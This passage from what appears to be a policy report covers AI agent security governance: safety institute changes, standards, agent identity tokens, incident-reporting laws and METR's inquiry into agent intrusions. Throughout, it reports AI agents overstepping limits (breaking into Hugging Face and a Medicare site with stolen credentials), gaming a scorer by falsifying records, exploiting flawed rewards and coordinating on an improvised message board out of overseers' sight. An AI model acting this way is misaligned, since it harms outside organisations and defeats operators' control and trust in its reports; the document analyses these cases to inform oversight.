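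eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* nevertheless called this a significant departure from the original mandate. AI Now's chief AI scientist had a different concern. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, warned that superficial checks in the name of security could approve systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships, and the government had announced one with Anthropic on the same day as the new name.

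The United States followed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be industry's main contact in government, and its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

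Carvao (2025) saw priorities shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name.

The governments did narrow the institutes' remits, as critics said, but work on misalignment largely survived. Ten days after renaming the British institute, Kyle warned in a statement to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 attacked real developers, and CAISI now counts a misaligned model as a security risk. However, the British institute dropped bias from its work, and a model can treat people unfairly even if nobody attacks it.

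The American phrase "demonstrable risks" is more worrying, because an institute that waits for a demonstration can't warn of the first case, though it can help with the next. In June 2025, an official could reasonably have said that nobody had demonstrated an AI agent breaking into a company on its own initiative, but OpenAI's agents did so thirteen months later.

CAISI's later troubles have probably mattered more than its name. In June 2026, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. By November, officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to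 use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### Hiring and shortages

Evidence on the workforce in 2026 comes mainly from public bodies, and it covers money and turnover better than the number of people with the necessary skills. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

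CAISI seems to have enough talented people, but keeping them is harder. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff are widely considered among the strongest in Washington. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up shares in Anthropic to lead CAISI in April, but the White House removed him after four days. His replacement left within months. Other researchers with well-paid jobs at AI companies may now hesitate to join.

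Governments have more established ways to recruit security staff. Trump's June order widened the cybersecurity hiring routes of the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA and protections for its staffing, but Representative Josh Gottheimer still questions whether the agency has enough people, MeriTalk reports. He also argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. In September 2025, AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director.

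None of this measures how many people can both secure a network and evaluate a model. The OpenAI inquiry suggests that even experts in one field don't have enough time to investigate a large incident. Three people from METR and Redwood Research had more than a thousand transcripts to study, many of them millions of tokens long. METR estimates that they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. They still had to accept much of what the AI assistants told them.

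Most operators will never have a team like that, but they may not need one. Under the Frontier Model Forum's division of work, developers deal with the model, while operators can isolate agents, restrict their access, monitor them and keep logs. A retailer with money for one specialist should therefore probably hire someone who can manage accounts and investigate a breach. The retailer can't retrain the model, but it can ask the developer for the results of behavioural tests.

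## Which standards cover agents, and what do they leave out?

A retailer with one security specialist can't work out every precaution for itself, so it will rely on published standards and guidance. Plenty is available, but most of it is voluntary and grew out of cybersecurity, so it covers the accounts and networks an agent uses much better than the reasons a model might misuse them.

### Four kinds of document

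Threat catalogues list what can go wrong, so that a team can check its system against them. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and "rogue agents" that depart from their intended purpose. ATLAS, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains, collects techniques for attacking AI systems. In July, however, AI agents themselves broke into Hugging Face. Much of what they did, such as using stolen credentials, fits better in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. Neither OWASP nor MITRE can make anyone use its lists.

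NIST's SP 800-53 is a widely used catalogue of security controls, including controls for access, network boundaries and incident response. US federal agencies have to apply it, while companies mostly adopt it by choice or because a customer insists. The Frontier Model Forum considers SP 800-53 and similar frameworks still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent, but says that models and harnesses fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security was not designed to handle. NIST is preparing supplements to SP 800-53 for AI systems. According to IDMWORKS, an identity management consultancy, two of the five planned use cases concern agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together.

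ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs itself. It requires the organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls and keep reviewing the results. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does this. The certificate covers the process for managing risk, but not whether any particular agent stays within its scope. Certification is voluntary, although a customer can demand it.

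European standards can carry more legal weight. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. A company that follows an officially recognised standard for such a requirement is legally presumed to comply with it. Separately, the European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements covering AI systems from design to disposal. It also focuses mainly on protecting the AI system from attack.

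Developers also write their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. The developer usually decides when a model has reached a level, and it can rewrite the framework or reorganise the people who apply it. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that made these assessments. The report came within days of OpenAI's announcement that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models.

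### Government guidance in 2026

NIST set out its plans for agents in February 2026 in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It will support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and research agent security and identity. NIST's page for the initiative, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes the planned guidelines as voluntary. In May, CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting agents. The guidance warns that autonomous systems become more dangerous when they connect to sensitive infrastructure, outside tools and internal permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*.

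NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on October 16, is the guidance closest to the OpenAI case. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

Their main new idea is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. This is a change from the working definition that the NIST presentation *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) used as recently as May, in which the AI system was the victim or target.

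"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Of the three versions of the retailer's leak, only the one in which the agent took a forbidden shortcut clearly qualifies. The version with the planted email doesn't, because an attacker gave the instruction, and the one with the manager's careless order probably doesn't either. The limits can be implicit, so the definition also covers AISI's agents, even though nobody had told them to leave strangers' software alone.

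The July message board is harder to classify. An agent that resumed its attack after another agent posted "GO" had received an instruction, but not from its operator. It is unclear whether the second agent counts as an adversary. Investigators would need to decide, because if it does, they would treat the first agent as a victim of something like prompt injection rather than as the cause.

### How a service can tell which agent is acting

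Suppose Omar, who works on the retailer's returns desk, asks an agent to refund an order. Before paying, the order system must verify which agent is calling, whom it is acting for, and whether that person has authorised this refund.

If Omar gave the agent his password, the order system would record the agent's actions as Omar's. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log can then show that an employee's account was used, but not whether the employee acted, an agent acted for him, or an agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The agent could also reach everything else Omar can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article from August 2026, describes sharing a password like this as a common way to get agents working quickly, but calls it "a bad idea in all contexts".

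Existing standards already allow a better arrangement:

1. The retailer's computing platform gives the agent an identity of its own. A standard called SPIFFE does this for ordinary programs by issuing each one a short-lived, signed document that states its name.
2. Omar logs in as himself and approves the refund. The retailer's login server then issues a token, a signed digital pass that names both Omar and the agent. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting limited access to an account, provides the basis for this.
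3. The agent sends the token to the order system and proves that it holds a secret key matching the token.
4. The order system checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted action. It then pays the refund and records both names.

In plain words, the token might contain the following:

```
on behalf of:     Omar, returns desk
acting agent:     refund agent, run 4471
valid at:         order system only
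may do:           refund order 8802, up to $40
may delegate:     no
expires:          10:05 today
```

The World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer recommends recording much the same details for any grant of authority. Her list, reported in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, also includes who made the grant and whether the agent may act alone or only jointly with someone else. A service can keep these records itself, query an official register, or accept signed evidence that the agent carries. Finland's e-Authorizations service works as a register that other online services can query in real time to check whether one person may act for another.

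Step 3 protects against credential theft. Anyone who obtains a password or an ordinary access key can use it, and NIST notes that such keys are often left unprotected in settings files and logs. OpenAI's agents could not have used the Hugging Face credentials they found in July if each credential had also required a secret key on its owner's machine.

Naming both parties also lets the order system limit the agent to what both are allowed to do. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this rule for agents that act for one person in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). If the agent may refund up to $100 and Omar may refund up to $40, the limit is $40. If Omar can read staff records but the agent can't, the agent still can't read them on his behalf. An agent that sorts every customer's support tickets works for the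 business rather than for one employee, so Thakker recommends that it act under its own name alone, with permission to read the queue but change only labels and routing.

#### What a shared credential destroys

A shared login, by contrast, has to allow whatever any of its users needs. If 1,000 programs share one login and only one of them has to write files, all 1,000 can write files. When a malicious file appears, the log shows only the shared login, so any of the 1,000 programs could have written it. Revoking the login would cut them all off at once, which an operator may hesitate to do while legitimate work is running. OpenAI's package service had a similar arrangement.

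A proxy program can add the login credential to each request so that the agent never sees it, but Thakker warns that if the proxy uses one credential for every agent, they still look identical in the logs. A proxy that adds a credential to any request an agent makes is also a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. It must check which agent sent the request and whether that agent may reach the destination.

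#### Where agent identity is still incomplete

Delegation becomes harder when agents call other agents. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control vendor Permit.io, describes agent A asking agent B to use service C. The service often receives B's credential but no record of what the original user wanted or allowed. If Omar's agent asked a payments agent to issue the refund, the request could reach the payment service without his $40 limit. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the original authority along the chain so that no agent could pass on more than it received.

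Agents also change more than ordinary accounts do. The Kantara Initiative, which works on digital identity, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its permissions stay the same (Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*). If the retailer's supplier replaced the model behind the refund agent, the agent would keep its name and access, but the new model might behave quite differently. Tang and Saadé propose letting operators revoke an agent's authorisation in response to its behaviour.

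NIST has done the most to bring this work together, but it hasn't finished. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began work on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper received about 650 replies, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said in the article that standards are normally much more mature by the time the centre begins a project.

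On October 27, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. Its actions should be logged in a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. The NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still open for comments, and a detailed practice guide is to follow.

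The project also starts from the perspective of the organization operating the agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the concept paper excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may cover them. Hugging Face was dealing with such agents in July. Even if OpenAI had given each of its agents a perfect identity, Hugging Face would have seen only the stolen credentials the agents presented.

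### Five failures from July

The table shows whether four sources of guidance call for a measure against each of five failures from the OpenAI case. "Partly" means the guidance covers one aspect of the failure or only its consequences.

| Failure | OWASP's agent list | NIST SP 800-53 | NIST's agent identity advice | October key practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many workloads shared one login | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
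| Agents reached the internet through the package service | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some tasks had no known solution | No | No | No | Not in the technical controls |
| Training rewarded probing | Partly | No | No | Not in the technical controls |
| Staff received an alert but let the run continue | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |

The October practices address the indirect route well. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted destinations, a monitored gateway for any network access agents need, and a search for unauthorised channels in both internal and external systems. The search matters most here, because a hurried team could have treated OpenAI's package service as its gateway and assumed that was enough.

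The agencies advise organisations to define severity levels in advance, run drills and build ways to stop agents quickly, which would also have helped the people on call in June. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should confirm that monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, and that senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. Such checks might have exposed the remaining way out before OpenAI restarted its tests in July.

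The agencies list a common severity scale as future work, so organisations still have to devise their own. Security teams already score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but Ghosh and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for agents, because a modest weakness in one component can cause serious harm once an agent combines it with others. In June, a score for the network scan alone would not have reflected the more worrying fact that agents were sharing what they found.

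No source clearly covers the unsolved tasks or the probing that training rewarded. OWASP comes closest on the probing, because its entry on rogue agents covers agents that exploit a flawed reward, but it describes the resulting behaviour rather than how to train a model differently. The October practices call for clear instructions about scope, but none of their ten technical controls involves checking that a task has a solution or reviewing what training has rewarded. They also advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, which is sound advice for whoever builds the sandbox but doesn't reduce the agents' tendency to do so.

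ISO/IEC 42001 would have the same entry in every row, because it leaves each organisation to identify its own risks. An organisation that identified unsolvable tasks as a risk would have to deal with them. Developers' frameworks could fill the gap, since developers control the training, but a framework that requires safeguards only before a model is released would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the attack.

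The main gap in these documents is therefore model behaviour, but it is not the main reason the intrusion succeeded. Three of the five failures were breaches of security rules much older than AI agents, and following those rules would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. A standard for model behaviour would matter more where an agent needs broad access to do its job.

Such a standard could require steps that an auditor can check, so it wouldn't have to certify a model's disposition, which nobody can verify. For example, a developer could have to show that someone had checked that each task could be solved, that agents had an accepted way to report a broken task, and that staff had reviewed a sample of the highest-scoring attempts for forbidden methods. AISI and OpenAI separately adopted some measures of this kind after their own incidents, but neither can require them of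 anyone else.

The documents also offer little to those harmed by agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that none of the companies harmed in the 2026 incidents was training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects that the October practices cover monitoring of the model, harness, host and network, but not of identities and access tokens. The service that an agent enters keeps its own record of which token was used and what was done with it, and the agent can't easily alter that record. Mitiga has a commercial interest in better monitoring, but Hugging Face's investigation supports his argument, because the stolen credentials helped identify the attacker.

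### Does compliance reduce incidents?

Most of this guidance is too new to judge by its results. In early December, the October practices were seven weeks old, and NIST's practice guide on agent identity did not yet exist. ISO/IEC 42001 is older, but most of the known agent incidents came to light only in 2026.

NIST supports its identity advice with experience from before agents, saying that lost and misused long-lived tokens have caused numerous substantial security incidents. That is a good reason to make tokens expire sooner, but it doesn't show that certified organisations have fewer agent incidents than uncertified ones.

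In the OpenAI case, even individual controls had mixed results. Network controls blocked one direct route to the internet, but removing the shared login didn't stop agents from setting up a new message board. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had removed the login would have recorded that control as a success.

Comparing companies that comply with companies that don't would also be difficult, because nobody agrees on the number of incidents. Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October, but thinks the real number is probably over 80. A company that follows the advice on monitoring will find more of its own incidents and may look worse than a careless competitor. But careful companies are more likely to seek certification, which would make certificates look more effective than they are.

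A retailer choosing a supplier can take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as reasonable evidence that someone at the supplier is responsible for AI risk, but the certificate provides much less information about the agent itself. The retailer would learn more by asking whether each agent has its own login, whether that login can be revoked without stopping the other agents, and how often the agent went outside its scope when a task turned out to be impossible.

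## Who must be told about an agent incident, and who investigates it?

A retailer can question the supplier of its own agent, but an organisation may not know that somebody else's agent has entered its systems, so it depends on the agent's developer or operator to tell it. In 2026, developers mostly decided for themselves whether and when to do that.

### Flaw reports and incident reports

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency behind the Medicare statistics site, about a "security vulnerability". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's response, drawing on almost 100 pages of its emails and texts. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff opened it almost 36 hours later. After the weekend, they began confirming that the weakness was real. The Prime Minister's office heard about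 it nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI had sent an incident report through a channel meant for flaw reports. A flaw report describes a weakness in a system so that its maintainers can repair it. The owner learns from an incident report that somebody has already got in, what they touched and whether they still have access. The owner then has to search logs, replace credentials and perhaps warn others, usually in a hurry. OpenAI explained the weakness in its email but also disclosed that a model had read internal files and created a test file on the server.

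Security professionals usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and the maker fixes it before the details are published. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI sends it to the software's maker, and OpenAI normally publishes only with the maker's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the maker doesn't respond. The policy sets no deadline.

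This worked well enough for Artifactory. OpenAI reported the June flaw to JFrog on July 6, and JFrog could reproduce the fault, write a patch and send it to every customer. But a patch repairs only the software, and by July 8 the agents had found another way out.

Coordinated disclosure works badly for that behaviour. A tendency to look for ways out is spread through a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer both made the model and found the problem, so a private report need never leave the company. If retraining only makes the behaviour rarer, waiting for a fix before publishing could mean waiting indefinitely. There is also less reason to wait than with a working exploit, which criminals can use, because news that a model attacks outsiders when its task is impossible mostly helps people who run agents or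 might encounter them.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It makes them report "critical safety incidents", which the statute defines in four ways:

- death or injury after somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission
- death or injury after loss of control of a model
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
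- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

California's AI safety law requires incidents to be reported within 15 days of discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that the deadline is 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Reports normally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists their contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

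New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says the 72 hours begin when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, so a company could investigate for weeks before the deadline began to run.

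An earlier version of the RAISE Act was stricter. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a reporting deadline that ran from when the developer had grounds for a reasonable belief that a qualifying event had occurred. These events included a model acting on its own initiative, if this suggested that it could cause critical harm. That wording would have fitted the 2026 incidents much better, but the final text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals it and adopts wording closer to California's law.

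In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists them as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act has a separate 15-day rule for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, but none of the agents discussed here was one.

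The GDPR, the European data protection law, requires the organisation responsible for personal data to report a breach, whoever caused it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
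| RAISE Act | Developer to New York's new office | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Developer to the EU's AI Office and national authorities | Awareness | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm |
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data to a data protection authority | Awareness | 72 hours |

None of these rules obliges a developer to tell the company whose systems its agent has entered.

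### Three timelines

The last three rows of this table show when a report would have been due if each case had counted as an incident and the reporting period had started on the day the developer found it.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Medicare site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent got in | July 11–13 | April at the earliest | June 18 |
| Developer found out | July 20 | July 24 | August 11 |
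| Developer told those affected | July 20 | July 27 | September 10 |
| Entry to discovery | 9 days | Up to 85–114 days | 54 days |
| Discovery to notice | Same day | 3 days | 30 days |
| New York's 72 hours | July 23 | July 27 | August 14 |
| EU code's 5 days | July 25 | July 29 | August 16 |
| California's 15 days | August 4 | August 8 | August 26 |

Most of these deadlines probably didn't apply. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. Only California's clause on deception might fit, because agents falsified parts of their own records to fool the scorer during a test of hacking rather than of honesty. The developer is the first to judge whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It seems to have done so, based on the evidence from July, but a company that preferred not to report could defend the opposite answer.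 New York's law was not yet in force.

The EU's five-day rule better fits an attack that gained administrator-level access at another company. But the AI Act covers models on the European market and exempts research and testing done before a model is released there. The internal model behind most of the attack was probably exempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Any duty under the GDPR fell on Hugging Face. If the private data that the agents copied included personal data about Europeans, Hugging Face had until about July 16, three days after it locked the agents out, to notify a regulator. It disclosed the attack publicly that day.

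Anthropic began its search on July 23, found the three cases the next day and told the affected organisations the following Monday. Again, no one was injured and there was no evidence that Claude had tried to deceive Anthropic, so California's law would not have applied. The EU's five-day rule might have applied, at least to Opus 4.7's intrusion into a company's live database.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. If that database held personal data covered by the GDPR, the company's 72 hours to report the breach began only when it heard from Anthropic. The third organisation had not answered when Anthropic published its account on July 30.

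In the Medicare case, the delay that angered the Australian government broke none of these rules, because the files held no personal information, nobody was hurt, the model was internal, and the victim was outside Europe. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament in October that reporting such cases was at their discretion and that they would welcome a duty to report them.

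A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay that Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* attributes entirely to OpenAI. OpenAI took 54 of the 84 days to notice the intrusion, which it found during a review of past runs. If it had then reported directly to the agency on California's timetable, the report would have arrived on day 69. Every deadline in these laws runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that rarely checks its records has little to report and misses no deadline. Lawmakers who want early warning would also have to require monitoring.

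Monitoring seems to help companies report incidents quickly. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testified that the company now watches models live during tests and that this let it tell the government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

Some behaviour falls outside all of these rules because it causes no measurable harm. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI knew for weeks but said nothing publicly until Reuters reported it in September. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* gives OpenAI's explanation that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described in public. The Next Web agrees that the wiki doesn't fit cleanly into any category in the EU code.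 The incident was still a useful warning, because agents that improvise a message board on someone else's website behave much like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI has since written two sets of rules for itself, one for stopping an agent and one for telling the public.

To stop agents sooner, OpenAI is connecting the monitors that read their reasoning to an on-call system. It aims to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before OpenAI expects a pause. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when responders let the run continue because nothing convinced them that it had to stop.

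The two periods add up to an hour, which is long given how fast these agents work. On July 11, an agent uploaded the malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and by 05:04 the stolen credentials were on the agents' message board. A pause an hour after the upload would have been too late to prevent that theft, but it would have come more than ten hours before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, at 16:07.

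OpenAI is also adding misalignment to its incident response plan. The plan will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, who may pause or restart a run, and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". It gives no deadline for those notices.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated September 16, sets the rules for publication. Any employee can flag an incident, and safety and alignment staff decide whether it deserves disclosure. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists the target times: six business days for a case that is ready to publish, 12 for one that needs a little investigation, and no fixed limit for complex cases, including those that may require notice to a third party. OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face attack in this last group, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular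 reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incidents that matter most to outsiders therefore have no fixed deadline. Early publication can expose a victim that hasn't yet fixed the vulnerability, which is a reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the victim privately.

The framework is still better than no disclosure, and OpenAI published six cases with it. In one, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The six cases did not include the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI had reported to Services Australia six days earlier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late, and that OpenAI is working on ways to report such cases to the US government.

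### METR's terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's invitation to METR and Redwood Research mattered because a company's report on its own failure leaves out whatever the company overlooked or preferred not to say. Before the inquiry, METR had set out what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, and METR's report describes what its team received.

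| METR's proposal | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind most of the attack |
| Complete records of relevant incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the activity |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
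| Searches of the training data | None, as causes in training were outside the scope |

OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the message board's beginnings in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. OpenAI also added one of the seven questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, to protect its intellectual property. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

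A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* goes too far in arguing that these redaction rights gave OpenAI broad editorial control and that nobody can call the result independent. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reported no such removals except those noted in the text. Its findings were also unflattering to OpenAI and contradicted the company's early account of the agents' goals. OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data.

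A footnote in the report is more troubling. METR writes that it depends on good relations with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the admission, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been more critical without these concerns.

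Anthropic plans to give METR more access for its review of Anthropic's incidents, including all the transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models.

### The case for a standing investigator

A permanent public body with legal powers wouldn't depend on companies inviting it back. It could order a company to preserve records on the first day and set the scope of its own investigation. It could also compare cases across companies, as aviation investigators do with accidents and near misses. Three developers had trouble with exercises from the same contractor in 2026, and each found this out separately.

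Australia already has something similar for ordinary cyberattacks. Its Cyber Security Act set up a Cyber Incident Review Board (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). The Act provides for the board's independence and an expert panel, and it addresses whether courts may admit information the board obtained from a company.

One objection to compelling people to cooperate with an investigation is that it makes them less candid. Engineers who expect an investigator to read their notes may write fewer of them, and lawyers will want to approve every answer. Keeping the evidence out of court should help, but it could also deprive a victim of material for a lawsuit.

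Secrecy is another problem, because an investigator looking for the cause in training would have to see how competing companies build their models, and would become an attractive target for spies. A board's reach is also limited, since an Australian board can summon an Australian agency far more easily than it can obtain training records from a company in San Francisco. Staffing may be the hardest part. CAISI, the US testing office, has struggled to keep its leaders, and a board that meets a few times a year would find it hard to keep people who can analyse a thousand enormous transcripts.

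Voluntary inquiries can also be quick. METR agreed terms with OpenAI eight days after the company admitted its role, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. A sensible compromise would be a small permanent body that investigates only cases where an agent enters an outsider's systems. It would have the power to demand records and the money to hire groups such as METR for the analysis. The problem of reach would remain, but a US body would have the least trouble with it because most of the leading developers are American.

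### The Australian inquiry

Australia's inquiry into the Medicare case was quicker and less independent than that. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with five other government bodies, including Services Australia, whose site the agent had entered and whose staff had missed the email.

On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published the inquiry's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that he released neither the findings nor the report itself, so the public knows very little about what the inquiry found. A possible exception appears in HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, which reports findings that security at the government agency fell short of current best practice. Most of the known chronology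 comes from emails and texts that reached parliament two weeks later through a senator's request.

The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for misaligned behaviour as well as intrusions by agents. A duty that broad could have covered the German wiki incident, which the American and European rules don't. The recommendation only asks the government to consider such a duty, but Albanese has promised that national standards due by the end of the year will require proper notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A new regulator would test models independently, and companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. The government hasn't yet set the reporting deadline.

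The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation into the Medicare intrusion, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

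## Who is legally responsible when an agent breaks into or damages a system?

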